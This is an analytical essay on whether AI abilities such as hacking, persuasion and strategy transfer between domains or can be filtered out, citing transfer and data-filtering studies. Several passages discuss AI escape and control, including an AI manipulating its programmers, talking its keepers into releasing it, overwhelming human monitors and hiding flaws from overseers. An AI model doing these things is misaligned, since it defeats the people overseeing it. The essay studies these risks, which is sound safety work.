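Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

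Hackenburg and colleagues' results contradict a looser version of this prediction, that AI would not beat trained people at persuasion, but they do not settle the exact version. Changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is only slightly against it. The debaters also had no team or AI tool to help them write. A fair test would ask people to do something clearly against their interest, and would let a team of professionals use software to find facts quickly, since speed was the AI's main advantage.

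### Strategy

The persuasion experiments cover neither the forecasting half of the prediction nor negotiation, in which both sides want something and can walk away. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

Zero Energy provides some indirect evidence about strategy. The models pursued one goal for many hours, chose their own intermediate steps and changed course when an approach failed. In Carlsmith's terms, this is agentic planning. But the goal was fixed, the network had no active defence, and the models could tell at once whether they had the right password data. Running a business or a military campaign means choosing among goals, facing rivals who adapt, and waiting months to learn whether a decision was good. The test also did not compare the models with human planners or organisations, so it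 does not show how skilled they are at strategy.

### Economic productivity and technology research

For economic productivity, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as it did without AI. The study compared people working with and without AI, so it does not show what an AI could earn alone.

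Writing code is only one step in selling software. Somebody also has to decide what is worth building, check the result and find customers. Similarly, Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist quoted by NHPR, said AI made political advertisements quicker and perhaps cheaper to produce, but not necessarily pivotal.

The Zero Energy runs provide a result outside mathematics, in technology research. Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of protocols and operating systems. Here too, AISI had no human research team attempt the same problem. Security research suits an AI because the AI can run experiments on a computer and see the results quickly. Bostrom's technology research domain also includes biotechnology and nanotechnology, which need laboratories and materials.

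The table sets out the evidence for each domain, with AI research included for comparison.

| Domain | Evidence | Compared with | Result | Missing from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI | One simulated company's defences | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Defenders who respond |
| Social manipulation, open | Hackenburg and colleagues | Average people and experts | AI led by 4.1 to 8.2 points | Unwilling listeners |
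| Social manipulation, covert | Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | An ordinary chatbot | 1 point in eight weeks | Human persuaders |
| Strategizing | AISI, indirectly | Nobody | Sustained planning towards a fixed goal | Rivals who adapt |
| Economic productivity | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Programmers without AI | Up to 180% more coding activity, 30% more releases | AI working alone |
| Technology research | AISI, indirectly | Nobody | New hacking techniques | Physical experiments |
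| Intelligence amplification | Owen and Bye | One published discovery by experts | At most 15% of the human gain, for models that had not seen it | Human guidance |

### Separate abilities or unequal conditions?

The rows use different scales, so we can't rank the domains by how far AI exceeds people. AI's four-point lead over champion debaters shows that it beat human experts, but its perfect record of twelve break-ins out of twelve doesn't show that it beat human experts at breaking in.

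Much of AI's apparent weakness in persuasion comes from limited access to the world. In the laboratory, AI moved opinion about 2.7 times as far as a random member of the public. In the eight-week experiment, one open conversation had about ten times the effect of covert persuasion, measured in standard deviations. Whether people had agreed to have an argument therefore mattered more than whether a human or an AI was arguing. Access also helped in hacking, where the faulty router let the models skip the first stage of the attack.

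Ease of checking explains another part of the pattern. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A computer can check the answers in both, as the Lean software did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude. Tadepalli thinks persuasion can show whether progress on checkable tasks extends to "fuzzy" ones, and takes the absence of AI persuasion from elections as a bad sign. The laboratory results suggest that progress does extend, because general-purpose models beat experts at a task with no answer key. Elections differ from the laboratory in access as well as fuzziness, so they can't show which of the two is holding AI back.

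Training effort is harder to assess because companies do not publish how much they spend on each skill. A model might be poor at evasion because evasion is a distinct ability, or because its developers never trained it to hide from a security team.

Evasion is still the best candidate for a separate ability in these results. When the same company tested two successive models, exploitation improved by 15 points and evasion by one. Access to the world cannot easily explain that difference, because the same set of simulated tests covered both skills. To rule out the other explanations, a developer would have to give a model as much practice at evasion as at exploitation, with feedback of similar quality, and see whether the gap remained.

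## Does training in one domain raise ability in another?

GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at exploiting security flaws, but whatever caused that improvement did almost nothing for its skill at evasion. Training in other skills may improve performance in more domains. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described two extremes, using the example of an AI that is superhuman at writing CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors.

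At one extreme, the AI's skill at writing kernels is attached. Its kernels are superb, but the skill works as if someone had plugged in a narrow, weak AI as a tool. That tool can't draw deeply on what the rest of the system knows, and what it learns about kernels doesn't help with anything else. At the other extreme, the skill is integrated. The AI writes kernels using general ability, specialist knowledge and clever ways of thinking, some of which also work in other fields. With a tiny amount of practice, it can apply what it has learned to a very different subject.

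Greenblatt's test is to try to move the AI's skill at kernels into a weak model. If the skill is attached, it will move, and people could then use the weak model themselves, though a little less smoothly than the original AI used the skill. If the skill is integrated, the new model will either be much worse at kernels or need so much general ability that it is no longer weak.

He thought the leading models of 2025 were much closer to the attached extreme for most of their skills, especially heavily trained ones such as competitive programming. He expected models to become more integrated as they improved, and to be much closer to the integrated extreme by the time AI could do virtually all human mental work. Even then, he thought they would probably integrate their skills somewhat less well than people do, because an AI can compensate with speed, memory and enormous amounts of training.

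Greenblatt supported the predicted shift by citing a paper on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. A commenter replied that a kernel-writing AI could correctly report that it specialises in kernels and still be bad at everything else. The paper also covered only GPT-4o and Llama 3, too few models to show a trend. Greenblatt answered that he relied more on his general sense of how much models such as OpenAI's o3 had improved at tasks outside their training. But outsiders don't know what o3's training included. Its skill at GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken, may not be an example of such improvement, because OpenAI could easily have trained it on web images that carry location data.

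Another commenter doubted that people transfer skills as much as they seem to. If someone who excels at one subject learns a second one quickly, the first may have helped, or the person may be clever. Research on chess players has the same problem. Experiments on AI can avoid it, because researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare each copy with the original.

### Training on mathematics alone

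In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, solely on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a stronger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving rewards for those that reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage scores.

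| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
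| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies of the model became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on all eight other tests, while the copy trained by imitation got worse on six of them. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject.

To find out why, Huan and colleagues compared each copy's choice of words with the original model's. When asked to write a resignation email to a boss, the copy trained by reinforcement learning departed from the original's preferred wording in only 14 places. The copy trained by imitation did so in 158, often using words such as "wait" and "alternatively", because it had learned to reason aloud about every request as if it were a hard mathematics problem.

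Huan and colleagues also calculated a transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. For the four tests that need little reasoning (the last four rows of the table), the index was +29 per cent after reinforcement learning and −41 per cent after imitation. The +29 makes the benefit look broader than it was, because nearly nine tenths of it comes from the conversation test, where the original model scored so low that an 18-point gain almost tripled its score. The gain on following instructions was less than a point.

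Where starting scores were very low, some of these gains may come from learning how to take a test. A model trained only to predict text may contain the information needed to answer a question but fail to give the answer in the form the test requires.

### Where the gains stop

The results in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) were less encouraging. The paper compares 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, the training raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere, but results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in coding and 24 elsewhere.

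Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on three copies of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, coding or "knowledge-intensive" subjects. The tests for the last domain covered medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else combined. It improved at coding but got worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. The coding copy also got worse on those tests.

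The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-intensive subjects, the domain it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that the loose reasoning these subjects require may include the stricter reasoning of mathematics, but that would not explain the decline. They also suggest that law, medicine and finance have no common pattern of reasoning and hardly form a single domain, which fits better. One of the 18 existing models, trained on finance, fell from 64 to 48 per cent at checking claims against tables.

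The two studies probably differ partly because they began with different models. Huan and colleagues used one that had only learned to predict text, so it could gain a lot from almost any practice at answering questions. Hu and colleagues used one that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

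They found no sign of the shift towards integration that Greenblatt expected. As models grew larger, gains in the trained domain increased more than gains outside it. But the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the leading systems.

Training in mathematics also seems to help coding more than training in coding helps mathematics. Hu and colleagues found this in their controlled experiment, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports the same imbalance for the narrower skill of choosing the best of several answers. Training a small model to choose between mathematical answers made it better at choosing between programs, but training it on programs did little to improve its choices in mathematics. One likely reason is that the rewards for coding are less reliable. A faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, while a mathematical answer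 can usually be checked automatically.

### From mathematics to conversation

Social manipulation has no answer key, so it matters whether practice at checkable tasks improves performance on open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this on copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy practised on 5,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another practised on 5,000 conversational requests. A reward model, a separate AI trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the second copy's replies without seeing a correct answer.

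| Test | Original model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but by less than conversation training did. Its gain was 45 per cent as large on AlpacaEval 2 and 71 per cent as large on Arena-Hard.

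To close the gap, the model needed both open-ended practice and a reward for more than the final answer. Another team's model had trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Using a reward model to score answers to the mathematics problems gave only 34.3, probably because two correct solutions differ in few ways that people care about. The score rose to 47.8 with questions from a wide range of subjects, and to 61.2 with conversational requests.

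Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters. An AI judged the conversations, so they also tried a different judge, which gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. Neither judge's scores show that people would have preferred the replies or changed their minds because of them.

Surprisingly, training a model on conversation also improved its mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give good reasoning higher scores even without being given the correct answer. Another possibility is that the original model already had most of the mathematical ability and needed only some training to use it. The speed of the improvement supports the second explanation. After 1,000 conversational requests, the model had made more than half of its eventual gain in mathematics and all of its gain in coding, while its conversation was still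 improving at 5,000.

If so, some of what looks like transfer in these experiments is a model learning to use knowledge it already had. A forecaster shouldn't expect such gains to continue indefinitely, because a model can learn to use the same knowledge only once. The experiments also used small models and mostly short tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about hacking a network or running a campaign.

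### Hacking as a by-product of coding

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit security flaws, which is the best-known case of a dangerous ability that a developer says it did not explicitly train. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *AI 2027* had predicted the same for its fictional Agent-1 a year earlier.

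Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, an outside benchmark of 898 known flaws.

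Training in coding would help a model exploit software flaws, because a programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to work out what input would trigger it and what the computer would then do. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. This resembles near transfer in people, and is much less surprising than chess lessons improving a child's mathematics would be.

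But Anthropic's account is a statement about its own training, not an experiment. The word "explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of relevant practice, since ordinary programming data contains security fixes and the internet contains many descriptions of attacks. To measure transfer, Anthropic would have to train a second version without that material and compare the two. The account also does not show how much further the model would have improved with deliberate training in hacking.

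Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more because they searched much harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

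Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so a general improvement may have helped less there. Exploitation can also require many correct steps in a row, so the small gains in reliability that Carl Shulman described could have produced much of the leap even if the model learned nothing specific to hacking.

Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the leap needs no special explanation. In *Claude Mythos #3*, he argues that the model fits the existing trend once we allow for its greater size and the time that had passed. We could test this by checking whether Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead in domains unrelated to coding. If it was, general progress would be enough to explain the leap. If it was ahead only in hacking, its training probably favoured hacking, whether or not anyone intended that.

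### Persuasion, scale and targeted training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model's scale on its persuasiveness from the effects of later training and of instructions. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured how far each model moved opinion on a scale of 0 to 100, usually by comparison with people who had no persuasive conversation.

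| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with leading companies' models | +0.6 |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance |
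| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve drafts and the reward model picked one. This increased how far a Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved opinion from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

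Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion will probably come more from later training and instructions than from scale. That is reasonable for the next tenfold increase in computing power, but it doesn't mean general ability matters little. Among the open models they gave identical conversational training, each tenfold increase raised persuasion by about 1.8 points. The largest of these models used some 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. On this trend, they would differ by almost 7 points, about three times the average gain from choosing between drafts.

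Their biggest effect may also not have come from training aimed at persuasion. It comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4o that were equal in scale and differed only in their later training. OpenAI's methods are not public, and the comparison doesn't show that the company was aiming at persuasion. If it was training the model to be more helpful or informative, the extra persuasiveness was a side effect, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability was.

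The effect of instructions suggests that models already have persuasive ability they don't use. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect by 27 per cent, from 8.3 to 10.6 points, without changing the model. The instruction also led models to make more checkable claims, and conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive, but accuracy often fell. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

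### Which abilities come with general improvement?

Hacking and persuasion both improved as models became more capable in general, so training can't fully separate either one from general ability. But deliberate work had more left to add in persuasion than in hacking. Anthropic says its model became very strong at hacking as a result of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. In the persuasion experiments, one well-chosen instruction improved persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

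This fits the results from the smaller models. Coding is close to hacking, and a computer can check the results of both, so training a model hard on coding gives it much of the practice a hacker needs. Conversation is further from mathematics, and its gains from mathematics training levelled off. A company that trained a model mainly on checkable tasks should therefore expect it to gain a good deal of hacking ability along with coding, and some persuasive ability, but the model would probably need open-ended practice to gain the rest.

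Abilities that depend mostly on published facts may appear in any model trained on a wide enough range of text, even without transfer from another domain. Agent-1 in *AI 2027* could help terrorists design biological weapons because it had PhD-level knowledge of every field and could browse the web. It had learned biology from its training text, not from practice at coding.

None of these experiments shows much about strategy. Scores on puzzle-like planning tests improved after mathematics training, but winning a struggle inside a company requires judging people and waiting months for results. If such judgement resembles law and medicine more than algebra, Hu and colleagues' findings suggest that practice at mathematics and coding would do little to improve it.

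The comparison between hacking and persuasion would be stronger if someone had run the same experiment on both. Researchers could train copies of one large model on coding alone and measure how much they improved at hacking and at persuasion. They could then give other copies an equal amount of direct practice at hacking or persuasion and measure how much those improved.

Greenblatt's test of whether a weak model can take over a skill has been partly run for persuasion. A small Llama model caught up with a version of GPT-4o, but the reward model that chose its replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. The result is therefore only partial evidence that persuasion is an attached skill. To complete the test, researchers would need to replace the reward model with a small one too and see whether the pair still matches GPT-4o.

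## Can one ability be left out or removed?

To avoid some dangers, developers would rather have an AI that never acquires a particular skill. The most ambitious such design is Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie". A "genie", in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for people, one after another, instead of pursuing long-term goals of its own. A behaviorist genie would understand materials and machines extremely well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but it would not model minds in more detail than its designers allowed. Of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, it could have technology research but almost no skill at social manipulation.

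### An AI that does not think about minds

According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, many possible problems with advanced AI seem to depend on the AI having a good model of human minds or of other AIs. The design has five aims:

- The AI should not manipulate its programmers. If it can't predict what would persuade them, it has a poor chance of talking them into anything.
- It should not commit "mindcrime" when it predicts people. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so an AI could create and destroy suffering minds just by making predictions.
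- It should not commit mindcrime in its own internal processes, some of which might also amount to minds.
- It should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, because an AI that reasoned about such a mind in detail might start acting on what that mind wanted.
- It should find it somewhat harder to improve itself, since an AI that redesigns itself has to understand how a mind works.

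Arbital calls the behaviorist genie one of the few candidates for a restriction that makes an AI safer to build without making it too weak to change the world. Yudkowsky later asked Ngo how a designer of nanotechnology could fail to notice people. The behaviorist genie is an attempt to produce something like that failure on purpose.

To do so, the AI would have to recognise every time it was about to model a person, including when it models anything people partly influence, such as the price of copper. It would also need what Arbital calls a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test must have no loopholes but still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work.

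The restriction would have to survive if the AI rewrote its own program. Arbital calls a lasting restriction of this kind an "epistemic exclusion". Its example is an AI that never learns or wants to learn what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. Deleting the AI's file on your basement would not be enough, because the AI might work out the contents from your electricity bill and your shopping.

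A simpler version of the genie would not modify itself, and human monitors would approve each new subject before the AI studied it. Refusing to approve psychology might mostly prevent the AI from modelling humans. But the monitors would have to review requests as fast as the AI made them, and Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that tries to set up a new area of human modelling every second.

A commenter on the article thought the idea could wait until people had run out of urgent things to think about. The commenter would be shocked if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety, except perhaps if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. The commenter also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If people had more or less solved the problem of controlling an AI,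 and it became dangerous only when it started thinking about people, something would be deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

The objection that this restriction would make an AI less useful is hard to answer. Arbital itself says that such an AI could not help in several obvious ways with working out what people value. A company that sold one would also compete with companies whose AIs could anticipate what a customer meant.

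The point about safety is only partly right. An AI with a bad goal and a mastery of nanotechnology could kill people without understanding them. But even a perfectly obedient AI could commit mindcrime by simulating people to answer a harmless question. An AI that was bad at modelling its makers would also be bad at hiding a flaw from them, so they would have a better chance of finding it in time.

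### Engineering for people

An engineer can't ignore people. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed from side to side because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its movement, which made the swaying worse. An AI that treated pedestrians as moving weights could have made the same design mistake. Its designers could give it a simple rule about how people walk on a moving surface, without mentioning beliefs or desires. But they would need to know in advance that the rule mattered, and they would need similar rules for every drug, staircase and control panel the AI designed.

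Following instructions may also require a model of the person who gives them. In the discussion below Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a participant called Paul doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting its user fairly well. To obey "do no harm", for example, it would have to predict what the user would call harm. Another participant thought an AI could make a burrito while avoiding unnecessary side effects, and tell people about any large effects it expected so that they could check them. It would not have to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of machine-made burritos on society.

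Paul had already objected that a genie needs people to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical. Someone has to understand what people want, so if the AI doesn't, its users have to do that work themselves.

Abilities are even harder to separate in language models, because these models learn from text that people wrote. A model that understands anger will be better at predicting how an angry letter continues. Even a physics textbook reflects its author's guesses about what students will find confusing. A developer could train an AI only on measurements and formulas, but the AI would miss most of what engineers have written about why their designs failed.

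Nobody has to go that far to test the general idea. Researchers have tried leaving much smaller subjects out of language models.

### Filtering out biology

Developers have two main ways to make a model lack knowledge of a subject. In data filtering, software removes text about the subject from the training data before the model is trained. In unlearning, developers change a finished model until it does badly on the subject but about as well as before on everything else. Both differ from training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place and changes only whether the model gives it in answers.

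In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know nothing about "dual-use" biology, facts that have peaceful uses but could also be relevant to biological weapons. They compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.

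The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase a small language model rechecked the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

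The standard test of this knowledge has four possible answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a stricter version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the four options together.

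On the stricter version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still above chance, through either remaining knowledge or informed guessing. Their scores did not appear to decline on 53 subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues also applied an unlearning method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject and preserves that activity for other text. It worked about as well as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the stricter one. But abilities that developers suppress after training tend to come back more easily than abilities a model never learned.

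Adding false biology to the training text gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The researchers created the false text by having another AI rewrite the dual-use documents with errors. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick up clues in the test questions.

The experiment has two important limits. The models were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests also measured only whether the models knew certain facts, and a model could know all of them and still be useless in a laboratory.

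### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents from the training data discards a lot of harmless text and can still miss a stray paragraph. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some of them quoted a little French, and the model learned basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filtered individual tokens instead of documents.

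They chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a closely related subject. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to have those. In the most thorough version of their method, software replaced every medical token with a blank marker, and the model never learned to predict the missing tokens. They did this with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

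The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable decline in biology, other sciences or the humanities. They answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, but followed everyday instructions nearly as well.

Rathi and Radford also calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, it was about one seven-thousandth of what they had used to train the filtered model. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with a figure of about one thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on leading systems. If larger models were making up for the missing text by reasoning from what they had learned elsewhere, the gap should have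 shrunk. But a model with 1.8 billion parameters can't reason very well, so much larger models could still reverse the trend.

### Filtering out hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of a far larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, and it could not recall them once other people had downloaded them. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

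Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained without the cuts. In its in-house test, a model gets three attempts to turn each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software into a working attack. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

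Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Scores near 100 per cent leave little room for differences to show, so a harder test might have revealed a larger effect.

Some scores on harder tests suggest this too. A table in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* shows K3.1 Pro nearly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 65.7 per cent against 66.4. On the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, it scored 20.7 per cent against 34.5. We would expect this pattern if the cuts had damaged its hacking and spared its coding. But K3.1 Pro was also far behind on Program Bench, another coding test, with 31.5 per cent against 65, so its weaknesses are not confined to hacking.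 An ExploitGym score for the version without the cuts would show whether they damaged its hacking, but the table does not include one.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing a model that pushed the limits of AI hacking. That is a narrower goal than making the model harmless, and Moonshot met it, since several closed models are better at hacking. Even so, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3.1 Pro was the best at hacking among models with published weights in tests by Artificial Analysis. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it while general coding keeps improving.

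That conclusion fits Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking, but Moonshot's result has two other possible explanations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so it may have kept what K3 had already learned about hacking, and the extra training may have taught it to use that knowledge. The filter may also have missed many of the security fixes in ordinary programming data, where they are scattered like the bits of French in GPT-2's English documents.

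Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot's comparison is more useful evidence because it includes scores for the model with and without the cuts.

### Knowledge and skill

Together, the three experiments suggest that specific knowledge may be easier to remove than a skill that follows from general reasoning, but they differ in so many ways that this is still only a hypothesis.

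| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability removed | Knowledge of dual-use biology | Medical knowledge | Exploiting software flaws |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| When the filtering began | At the start of training | At the start of training | After K3 had been trained |
| What the test required | Knowing facts | Knowing facts, answering health questions | Carrying out long tasks |
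| Result | Chance level on the stricter test | About chance level on two exams | 81% instead of 90.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues offer a reason to expect such a pattern. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so a filter can find most of those documents. The researchers contrast facts with what they call propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text. Other researchers had filtered abusive text out of training data with much less success, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because writing abusive text doesn't require precise knowledge.

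Exploiting a software flaw seems to take both some specialised facts and the understanding of programs that every good programmer needs. If hacking and coding share machinery, as Yudkowsky thinks, a developer can't remove that understanding without making the AI worse at coding.

Some facts are also harder to remove than others. A model that has never seen a compound's boiling point might estimate it from the behaviour of similar compounds, but it could not work out the compound's brand name from chemistry. The difficulty may depend on whether the rest of the training data implies the missing material. If so, a filter that works on a weak model could fail on a strong one, because the strong model would be better at inferring what the filter had removed.

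The hypothesis would be weakened if a large model trained from the start without any material on hacking became an excellent programmer but could hardly exploit a flaw. That would mean exploiting flaws depends on specific knowledge, and Moonshot's modest result probably came from filtering too late. The hypothesis would also be weakened if a model that reasoned as well as today's best systems scored highly on medical facts after a filter as thorough as Rathi and Radford's.

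A cheaper test would use the two versions of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot already has. Researchers could give both a quiz about the names and histories of well-known security flaws. If the hypothesis is right, the cuts should have lowered the quiz score much more than the score for exploiting flaws. If both scores fell by the same small amount, the more likely explanation is that the filter let too much through.

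On this hypothesis, the ability to model minds should be among the hardest to leave out. Novels, court records, advertisements and forum arguments all contain information about people, and no list of keywords would catch them all. Researchers could still try a small version of the behaviorist genie by removing psychology, fiction and argument from a model's training text and measuring how well the model persuades people, using experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues. If it were much less persuasive than an unfiltered model but equally good at engineering, Yudkowsky's design would look far more practical than the hacking result suggests.

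## How does separability change a forecast?

A behaviorist genie, an AI that couldn't model minds, would have little chance of talking its keepers into releasing it, but it might still design a deadly virus for anyone who asked. Leaving out an ability prevents only the outcomes that depend on it, so to forecast an outcome we need to know which abilities it requires and how likely an AI is to have each one. Theorists' estimates of how many abilities an AI would need to take control of the world range from one or two to nearly all of them.

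### Crucial capabilities

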